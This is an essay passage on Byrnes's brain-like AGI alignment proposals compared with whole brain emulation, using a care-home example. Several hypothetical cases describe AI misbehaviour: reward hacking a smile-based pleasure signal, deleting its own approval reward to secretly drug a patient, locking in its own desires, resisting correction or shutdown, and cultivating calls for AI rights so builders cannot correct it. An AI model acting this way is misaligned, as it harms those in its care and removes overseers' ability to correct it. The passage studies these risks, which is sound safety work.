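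The optimist sees no reason why pride should ignore long-term effects. A machine that took pride in respecting people would notice that its actions were gradually changing their judgement, and would count this against those actions. In the example, the ten steps would bring back the full 0.6 of disapproval if the machine judged them as one plan and imagined how Ruth, as she is today, would react. If it judged each step separately, or imagined a future Ruth who was used to the drug, it would go ahead.

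Byrnes thinks a machine might judge the whole plan because people can take pride in the story of their whole lives. Being kind now and helping bring about a good future could then be part of the same self-image. The pessimist calls this vague and points out that the present and the future will still conflict.

Unplanned drift is harder to prevent. The machine might repeat whatever pleased the residents and didn't worry the staff, much as human customs change with local incentives and little forethought. Byrnes replies that he mostly expects a single superintelligent AI to end up in charge, with more foresight than a culture has. If many machines competed instead, their norms could drift as human ones do. He now thinks the pessimist was wrong to consider the problem unsolvable in principle, but he still thinks the design could fail this way.

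### Whether innate reactions should keep learning

A brain-like learner has to keep learning facts to be of much use, but engineers have more choice about whether to keep correcting its emotional reactions and desires. The "visceral reaction updating dilemma", which made its emotion concepts hard to label, applies here too.

Suppose they taught the machine to recognise pleasure mainly from smiles, and the new drug turns out to make people smile while they feel wretched. Ruth reluctantly tries it. The machine has read in her diary that she hates it, so it first rates her pleasure at −0.5. But her smile produces a training signal of +1, and each evening the machine corrects a fifth of the error:

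rating after n evenings = 1 − 1.5 × 0.8ⁿ

The rating is −0.2 after one evening, just above zero after two and 0.51 after five. The machine still knows what is in the diary, but Ruth's misery no longer bothers it. This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy the reward signal instead of its purpose. Byrnes compares the process to a river flowing to the sea, because learning keeps pushing towards whatever the signal rewards and tends to find a way round any particular barrier.

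If the engineers had stopped the corrections before the drug arrived, the rating would have stayed at −0.5. But suppose Ruth later loses her speech and communicates through a brain implant. A reaction the machine learned from faces and voices may not respond to her. The machine's ideas will change too. It might discover that what people call pleasure is several different things, and its old reaction could attach to any of them, or to none. Byrnes thinks the machine might then form preferences almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace its old concepts with new ones it has no feelings about.

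The learning switch Byrnes proposes for the brain is a partial answer. It mostly stops social reactions from updating when nobody else is present, so most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends. Engineers could copy this, but it wouldn't protect Ruth from the drug, because she is sitting in front of the machine and smiling. Byrnes used to associate pausing the updates with kindness, but he now thinks that pausing alone produces things like phobias and caution, and that kindness requires the reward to respond to the right thing, such as a belief that someone is happy.

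Human-like drives may still handle new situations better than a fixed goal would. When people consider whether a strange future would count as human flourishing, they imagine it from different angles and consult their own feelings. A machine that simply had "human flourishing" as its goal couldn't do this, so Byrnes expects it to make blatant mistakes. The commenter who raised slavery was less sure, because language models such as Claude can already reason about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases with intuitions they picked up in training. Byrnes had addressed a similar argument in the post. He thinks science fiction in the training text covers many of the odd cases people try, so the models have yet to face truly new ones.

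The engineers face a similar choice about whether to fix the machine's values permanently. A permanent rule against secret drugging, for example, may fail in circumstances they never imagined, and fixing values in general would rule out the kind of moral progress that ended slavery. But if they let the values change, they can't predict what the machine will want after radical changes in technology and understanding.

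As with the reactions, Byrnes leans towards letting the values keep changing. He would first use the machine to think about new technologies and advise people on them before anyone deployed them. This would postpone some of the difficulties, though he accepts that philosophical thinking alone could upset the machine's concepts. He also hopes the machine would use foresight to protect the values most important to it.

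### A machine that can edit its own drives

People can't edit their brainstems to turn down their compassion, although an emulated person might be able to. A machine with access to its own code could set its sympathy to zero so that Ruth's misery no longer bothered it, or make itself believe that she was happy.

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes explains why such a machine might not want to fool itself. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, Byrnes wouldn't alter his own mind to believe that a paper circle on his ceiling was the moon. He judges plans by what he values now, and he values the real moon. A machine that cared about Ruth would reject false comfort for the same reason.

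A commenter replied that humans fail at this all the time. Byrnes's own account of sympathy suggests how this happens. People seldom decide to stop caring about someone, but looking away brings relief and can become a habit. The moon argument applies to deliberate plans, but a machine that could make many small adjustments to itself might lose its concern for Ruth without planning to.

Byrnes generally expects capable machines to protect their desires from change. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines a man who is desperate to prevent nuclear war and turns down a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to start craving them. A machine could likewise lower its own learning rate, avoid experiences that might change its desires, or add a way to inspect and undo each change.

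Engineers would welcome this if the machine's desires were good. But a machine that had come to see Tom as a set of readings would protect that attitude too. Which desires it locked in might depend on the order in which it acquired them. Byrnes doesn't think this resistance is inevitable, since people are often glad their desires have changed with age.

He tentatively thinks that a machine built to any of his plans would want to keep its drives, if the plan worked at all, but admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully. The conflict between sympathy and approval is one reason for doubt. The machine could plan to delete its approval reward and then drug Ruth. It would judge that plan by its current drives, so sympathy would still count 0.55 in favour and approval 0.6 against, assuming the deletion itself adds no further disapproval. It would reject the plan by only 0.05. If the drug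 lifted Ruth's mood by 1.3 instead of 1.1, sympathy would count 0.65 in favour, and the machine would delete its approval reward and drug her.

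## Compared with copying a whole person

An emulation of a trustworthy nurse might never consider drugging Ruth. Suppose Anna, the student's old friend, worked as a nurse for 25 years before engineers scanned her brain at fifty, and her emulation now runs the care home. People might expect the emulation to treat Ruth well because its social drives already work, its character has formed, Anna's colleagues know how she has behaved, and its abilities have familiar limits. A brain-like learner with copied drives would have only the drives, and only as much of them as engineers had managed to copy.

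### Reasons to trust an emulated person

An accurate emulation of Anna would include even the undiscovered parts of her social drives. Engineers who copy only the drives can include only the parts they have found, and Byrnes doubts that they will find everything. He thinks they can more realistically hope to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that produces 80 per cent of human social intuitions and behaviour. The missing part might still include something that keeps sympathy from going wrong.

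Byrnes describes an easy and a hard way to argue that a human-like AI is safe. The easy argument applies if the AI is within the human range in every respect, because everything we know about people then applies to it. An accurate emulation would nearly meet that condition on its first day. A learner with copied drives would not, since it would grow up without a human body or community and might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human skull could hold. Its designers would need the hard argument, which explains how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions. Byrnes says this explanation would take a textbook that nobody has written.

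Anna's record is also useful evidence. Perhaps she once told a family about a dosing mistake that nobody else had noticed. A new machine has no such record, though its designers could raise many versions, test them in thousands of invented situations and keep the best. Byrnes doubts that such tests would be enough, even combined with interpretability.

But Anna's record only helps if the emulation still behaves like Anna. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post, argues that this is hard to achieve. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all change how people learn or feel by slightly altering the brain's chemistry. An emulation with small errors in the rules for how its neurons change might talk like Anna for a minute and then drift into something like drunkenness or insanity. The post also expresses doubt that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy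 in circumstances Anna has never faced, such as being able to copy herself or run a large part of the world.

A copied person might keep her familiar human limits for a while. The post estimates that an early emulation would run at most about five times as fast as a person and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to be much faster, because its programmers would understand the brain's methods and could rewrite them to suit computer chips. Chips switch about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if programmers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running computations in parallel, the learner could think 1,000 times faster than a person, a speed at which nobody has seen how human drives behave.

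### What one person's history adds

Anna also brings a history that has nothing to do with nursing. Her brother cheated her out of their mother's house, and she has never forgiven him. A patient once attacked her, so she is wary of men who raise their voices. She would do almost anything for her two daughters. None of this matters much while she is one nurse among many. If her emulation became as powerful as the machine in Ruth's care home, it might use that power to favor her daughters and hurt her brother.

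Other people could reasonably object even if Anna had no grudges, because nobody elected her. An emulation project has to choose whom to copy, and that choice gives one person a claim to power that everyone else lacks. Copying many people would spread the power, but every scan with current methods destroys a brain.

A learner with copied drives would start without Anna's enemies, fears or family. It would also be less likely to form grudges if its designers kept the friend–enemy parameter positive. But somebody would still have to decide whose approval it wanted, so the people who set up the machine would have the claim to power instead of the person scanned. The public might find that harder to notice than putting Anna in charge.

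Leaving out Anna's history also removes some of her reasons to be kind. She may be patient with Ruth because she remembers nursing her own mother, or honest because she promised an old teacher she would be. Her concern for humanity may have grown out of attachments to a few people. The new learner has no attachments yet, so its builders would have to give it experiences that produce some.

### Evidence about upbringing

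The Bucharest Early Intervention Project tested what happens when children with ordinary human drives lack normal care. In 2001 its researchers began recruiting 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from six Romanian institutions. They drew names from a hat to decide who would go to trained foster families and who would stay in institutional care, according to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their families.

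When the children were 12, Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues measured callous and unemotional traits, such as lack of guilt and indifference to others' feelings. Children who had lived in orphanages scored higher than those who never had, according to Tulane University. The effect of foster care is less clear. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review that covers the trial, reports no significant difference between the average scores of the foster care and institutional groups. But children in the institutional group were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off for high callousness. Foster care may have prevented some severe cases without changing most children much. Results based on a cut-off can depend on a few children, so I treat this one as suggestive.

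The trial may also understate the effect of institutions. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* explains that many children in the institutional group later moved to families, because the researchers had agreed not to interfere. By the age of about 12, children in the two groups had spent anywhere from 4 to 100 per cent of their lives in institutions.

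Among boys, foster care seemed to reduce callousness partly because caregivers responded when the boys were upset. Caregivers' warmth did not explain the effect. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that people come to see someone as a friend when good things happen in that person's presence, since being comforted is a very good thing for a frightened child. If that is how it works, a machine that never got upset would not learn from being comforted, even if people spoke to it kindly.

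Other results from the trial are more consistent. Psychiatric News' *Quality Family Placement Has Dramatic Impact on Child Development, AJP Study Finds* reports that the foster children had higher IQs and less mental illness over two decades. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* finds that they were also less irritable at 16.

Later care doesn't always repair the damage. Another study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romanian institutions. The adoptive parents were advantaged and highly motivated, according to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that children who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected. Many of those who had stayed longer still had problems as young adults, including with attention and social behaviour. *Childhood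 post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, from 2026, found more improvement among those who had received psychological treatment or special help at school. Compassion may also be hard to teach late. In a trial covered by the review of callousness, six weeks of compassion training had no significant effect on teenagers in foster care.

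Twin and adoption studies mostly cover a much narrower range of homes, and within that range the choice of home seems to matter less. In 2006 Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin analysed parents' ratings of kindness and helpfulness in more than 9,000 pairs of British twins. They estimated that the home and other shared surroundings explained 47 per cent of the differences between children at age 2 but only 3 per cent at age 7, while the share explained by genes rose from 32 to 61 per cent. In 2002 Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman pooled 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour and attributed about 41 per cent of the variation to genes and 16 per cent to shared surroundings. The rest came from experiences siblings don't share and from measurement error.

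Adoption separates the two influences more directly. In 1984 Sarnoff Mednick and colleagues published a study of Danish adoptees that compared sons' criminal convictions with those of both sets of parents:

| | Adoptive parents not convicted | Adoptive parents convicted |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological parents not convicted** | 13.5% of sons convicted | 14.7% |
| **Biological parents convicted** | 20.0% | 24.5% |

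Adopted children's convictions were linked more strongly to their biological parents' convictions than to their adoptive parents'. The link with biological parents held for property crime but not for violence, so it may have little to do with compassion.

These studies are compatible with the Bucharest trial. Most family homes may supply whatever a child's social drives need, so that differences between those homes matter little, while an understaffed orphanage may fail to supply it. A designer can't conclude from the twin studies that upbringing is unimportant for a machine, because every twin had a human body and somebody to look after them. It is also unclear which parts of a home children need and whether a machine would need the same ones.

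### Why a loving family would not be enough

In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a child responds to love because of inborn machinery. An AI that wanted only paper clips would learn from the same parents how to get them to buy paper clips. Programmers who wanted an AI to turn out well if people treated it well would have to write that response into it. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to make the AI kind regardless of its upbringing.

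Copying the social drives would supply at least some of this machinery, but the effects of a good childhood still might not last. Byrnes compares a brain-like learner to a grown child who moves to a distant city and drops the habits that don't suit life there. The learner never stops learning, so Byrnes's starting assumption is that its drives and later surroundings will matter more than its childhood. Knafo and Plomin's finding that the home's influence fades is consistent with this.

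He also sees reasons why a machine's childhood could matter more than a person's. A young adult has years to discover that their parents were wrong about something, but a powerful machine might do something irreversible in its first week of freedom, or edit its own code to preserve the desires it grew up with.

A learner running at 1,000 times human speed could go through 20 years of experience in about a week, but live conversation would still happen at human speed. If its upbringing included 5,000 hours of conversation, that would take seven months, even without breaks. Ten copies could cut this to about three weeks by each talking to a different person and then merging what they had learned, though a rival company that skipped the conversations would still finish first. Byrnes would therefore like the machine to learn mostly by watching recordings, which it can speed up. He notes that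 children in most cultures learn far more by watching adults than from deliberate teaching. But his account of approval reward still requires some live contact.

The machine's life would differ from a child's in other ways. A toddler who hits a playmate may get hit back, cry, tire and want a hug, and each could train a social reaction. A machine without a body would experience none of these unless engineers simulated them. If Ruth took ten seconds to answer a question, a machine thinking 1,000 times faster would wait for what felt like almost three hours. Engineers could copy a good upbringing a million times, but every copy would include its flaws. Human customs are also built around people who age, die and exist only once. If one copy promised Ruth not to read her memoirs, it isn't obvious whether the promise would bind the others.

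Anna's emulation would face many of the same changes, but with fifty years of habits and memories. These might steady her, but they might also suit her new life badly, because her brain learned to control a particular body and respond to its signals. Byrnes thinks this may not be a huge problem, since people adapt to paralysis and the removal of glands.

### Copying with and without understanding

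An emulation project needs a scan of one person's brain and the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. A human brain has about 170 trillion connections. If each takes roughly 100 bits to describe, the wiring takes about 2 million gigabytes to store. In principle, engineers could run the emulation without knowing why that person is kind.

A project to copy human drives needs an explanation of kindness, but not anyone's memories. With that explanation, designers could remove spite or strengthen sympathy. Research on whole brain emulation could help explain kindness. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that any useful discoveries about reward circuits will come long before a finished emulation.

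The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that engineers can emulate a brain without understanding it, as long as they know how each kind of cell turns inputs into outputs. Byrnes would like this to be true. If engineers could emulate a kind and clever person with a file that stopped working whenever anyone tampered with it, people could run many copies and ask them to work on AI safety, and nobody could turn the file into something worse.

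But he doubts that such a file is possible, because neurons are so strange. During breastfeeding, for example, oxytocin neurons fire together every few minutes to release milk. This pattern is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to build a model in which it arose from the properties of single cells, even though they knew what result to expect and the cells were unusually easy to reach. An emulation project would have to do the same for countless patterns that nobody has described, and would have no way to tell whether its models were right.

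Other neurons are affected by what happened hours earlier. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food will avoid that food later. Within about half an hour, the new taste starts two chemical processes in the cortex, one lasting roughly three hours and the other roughly eight. A researcher who assumed that the neurons responded only to the last few seconds would find their behaviour baffling. Byrnes thinks similar slow processes may affect how people reason, for instance by making it easier to return to an idea from earlier the same day.

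Byrnes also doubts that copying the brain without understanding it would involve fewer parts. The thalamus has junctions where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of the neurons sends signals through branches that normally receive them. If the brain has many such oddities, the list of components to measure could be as long as the list of circuits to understand. Understanding the circuits also saves computing power. Byrnes points out that even the fastest computers can't simulate every transistor in the 1972 video game *Pong* quickly enough to play it, though any programmer can rewrite the game.

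Machine learning might get round these problems by filling the gaps. A commenter on Byrnes's argument suggested recording everything that mice do in a laboratory full of sensors, then training a neural network to behave like them. In principle, the same method could copy a person without much neuroscience. But a network that imitates Anna's behaviour may produce it by a different process and act differently in situations the recordings don't cover.

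*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay, treats this as part of a larger danger. It accepts that a true emulation would probably help humanity, but argues that researchers would first have to produce partial ones, such as an accurate model of how cortical neurons learn. AI companies could use those to build more capable systems with nothing of Anna's character. Research would then do harm at every stage before a full emulation, which it would probably never reach. A secret project might avoid this, but according to the essay, it is somewhat implausible that one could reach an emulation without leaks, and doubtful that anyone could copy a whole brain without testing partial models along the way.

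Byrnes agrees with the essay about projects that aim at emulation, except for wiring maps, because he expects them to reveal more about innate drives than about how the cortex learns. He also thinks that publishing an account of the social drives would do little to speed up AI, since developers can build a powerful learner without knowing where human kindness comes from.

The essay's author replied that research that avoids the core of how intelligence works is probably safe but also too shallow. For example, it may not explain how a mind keeps its values as it examines and changes itself. Byrnes answered that parents leave the world to their children without solving that problem, and that a good disposition may be the most anyone can ask for.

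I find the essay persuasive about emulation and less so about drives. Its argument still applies to a project that maps a whole brain to find the drives, because other people could use the same map to study the cortex. Editing the drives is also dangerous, because anyone who can remove spite can also remove sympathy, and Byrnes expects competition to favour ruthless and selfish machines over generous ones.

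A badly copied drive could be worse than none, because a machine with a distorted concern for people might keep them alive in misery, whereas an indifferent one might kill people in its way. When a reader raised this kind of risk, Byrnes replied that future programmers would probably give AIs some distorted version of human values anyway. He thinks better knowledge of the drives would, on balance, reduce the danger, though he says reasonable people can disagree.

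### Which could arrive in time

Neither route looks likely to be ready before very powerful AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good at AI research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

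Brain research is much slower. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Max Schons, who works on brain emulation, is quoted as estimating that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, though he says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. According to the post, even this first version would be unable to learn and would not preserve a particular person's character.

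Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A designer wouldn't need all of them, since many control things like digestion, but nobody yet knows which ones to study first. Byrnes hopes wiring maps will help identify those.

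AI will probably speed up both kinds of research, though some steps take a fixed amount of time. The post on emulation estimates how long the main ones would take after the arrival of AI that could do all the thinking:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change, partly by growing them in dishes | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan, emulate and check at least one mouse | 2 to 4 months |
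| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

Most of this has to happen in order. The post concludes that the work would take about six months with extraordinary luck and could easily take more than a year.

Mapping the drives would require much less scanning than copying a whole person. The post estimates that 16,000 microscopes of a kind not yet available could scan a whole brain in a year. At that rate, 13 of them could scan a cubic centimetre of tissue, roughly the size of the human hypothalamus, in a year. Covering the brainstem and comparing people would take more scanning. Working out what each circuit computes would be harder than scanning it, and no animal experiment can easily test whether people want the approval of someone who is absent. I would not assume that AI could finish this work faster than an emulation.

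Either project might therefore depend on governments or companies agreeing to pause AI development. Suppose such a pause lasts a year on average and is equally likely to collapse in any month. The chance that it outlasts a project of T months is

e^(−T/12)

This is 37 per cent for a one-year project and 5 per cent for a three-year one. The post estimates that spending 100 million dollars on emulation today would later save about a third of a month, which would raise the 37 per cent by less than one percentage point. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for mapping drives, so the same money might have a larger or smaller effect there.

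Superhuman AI researchers could also take over the search for human social drives. People would then have to trust these AIs' account of what makes humans kind, but Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such systems.

### Machines that learn from human text

The AI in these forecasts is developed from language models, which learn human concepts from text. Developers can therefore try to train human-like motives without scanning anyone's brain or identifying any human drives. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that Byrnes's theory of the brain has little relevance to AI safety if language models are enough for general intelligence.

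In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that developers have an advantage over evolution. Evolution couldn't make early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model has a concept of honesty before developers start to shape its behaviour. It can understand honesty without caring about it, as a psychopath can, but Carlsmith thinks that having the concept early makes honesty more likely to become part of the model's motives.

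He also argues that how human-like an AI needs to be depends on its job. If an AI used enormous power to pursue its own idea of a good future, a small error in its values could be disastrous. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can have less human-like motives. He compares such an AI to a program that sorts photographs, which may make mistakes no person would and still be reliable enough to use.

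Byrnes's proposal benefits less from this tolerance for error because designers of a social-instinct AGI leave its goals open, so they need it to have good values as well as be obedient. Human-like motives may also make obedience harder. As Carlsmith notes, people generally resist death and brainwashing, and an AI that accepts correction has to accept the equivalent of both. Anna's emulation would have the same reasons to refuse as a person. A learner with copied drives might refuse too, unless it wanted to live up to someone who valued accepting correction.

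Carlsmith's argument is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability that could help with safety research. He still thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives would be extremely dangerous, and he wants developers to move on from that situation quickly. Copied drives might be useful at that later stage, if anyone understood them by then.

### What people would owe the new mind

Byrnes thinks brain-like AGIs would be conscious even if their designers tried to prevent it. Others doubt that any computer program can be conscious. If Byrnes is right, both routes create someone who can be harmed. This is especially clear with Anna, because she would remember being a person and might beg not to be switched off.

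Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that it would be extremely hard to keep such beings safe for us and also treat them well. Engineers would want to confine a new AI, deceive it in tests, rewrite its desires and delete it if it failed. Most people would be appalled if someone did these things to Anna. We could avoid this problem by not creating AIs that deserve moral consideration, but Bradley and Saad think that option may be unrealistic or may not last.

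Copying only the drives avoids some wrongs. No one has to die in a scanner, and designers can leave out loneliness and despair. But the designers would have to raise the machine from nothing, probably many times. If each attempt gave it 20 years of experience in a week, 50 failed attempts would add up to 1,000 years of life, and each attempt might end in deletion.

Sympathy itself might also hurt. In the earlier example, the student got a reward of −0.27 from seeing her boss miserable. A machine running a hospital might get such rewards all day, at 1,000 times human speed and in thousands of copies. Programmers could add 1 to every reward, which would turn −0.27 into +0.73. If the machine runs indefinitely, this raises the value of every situation by the same amount:

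increase in V = 1 / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, every value rises by 10, so the machine ranks its options as before and behaves the same. Nobody knows whether it would feel better. If suffering depends on how a reward compares with what the machine expected, the change would not reduce it.

Creating a mind that craves its makers' approval is also uncomfortable. Children want their parents' approval too, but parents don't choose how strongly, and children usually grow up and leave. Yudkowsky has argued that people should avoid creating conscious AIs until they know much more, because they can't undo it. Byrnes mentions a bleak argument on the other side, that if AI is going to replace humanity anyway, it may be better for the AI to have feelings and something like human values than for nobody to be left to experience anything. He says he hasn't thought about this much and has no good answers.

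Byrnes expects many people to care about AIs with charm and expressive faces, whether or not those AIs are conscious, and he expects calls for AI rights and independence to grow. A machine that wanted approval would have a motive to encourage those calls. It might then be politically impossible for its builders to switch it off or correct its drives, even if they had found a serious mistake in them.
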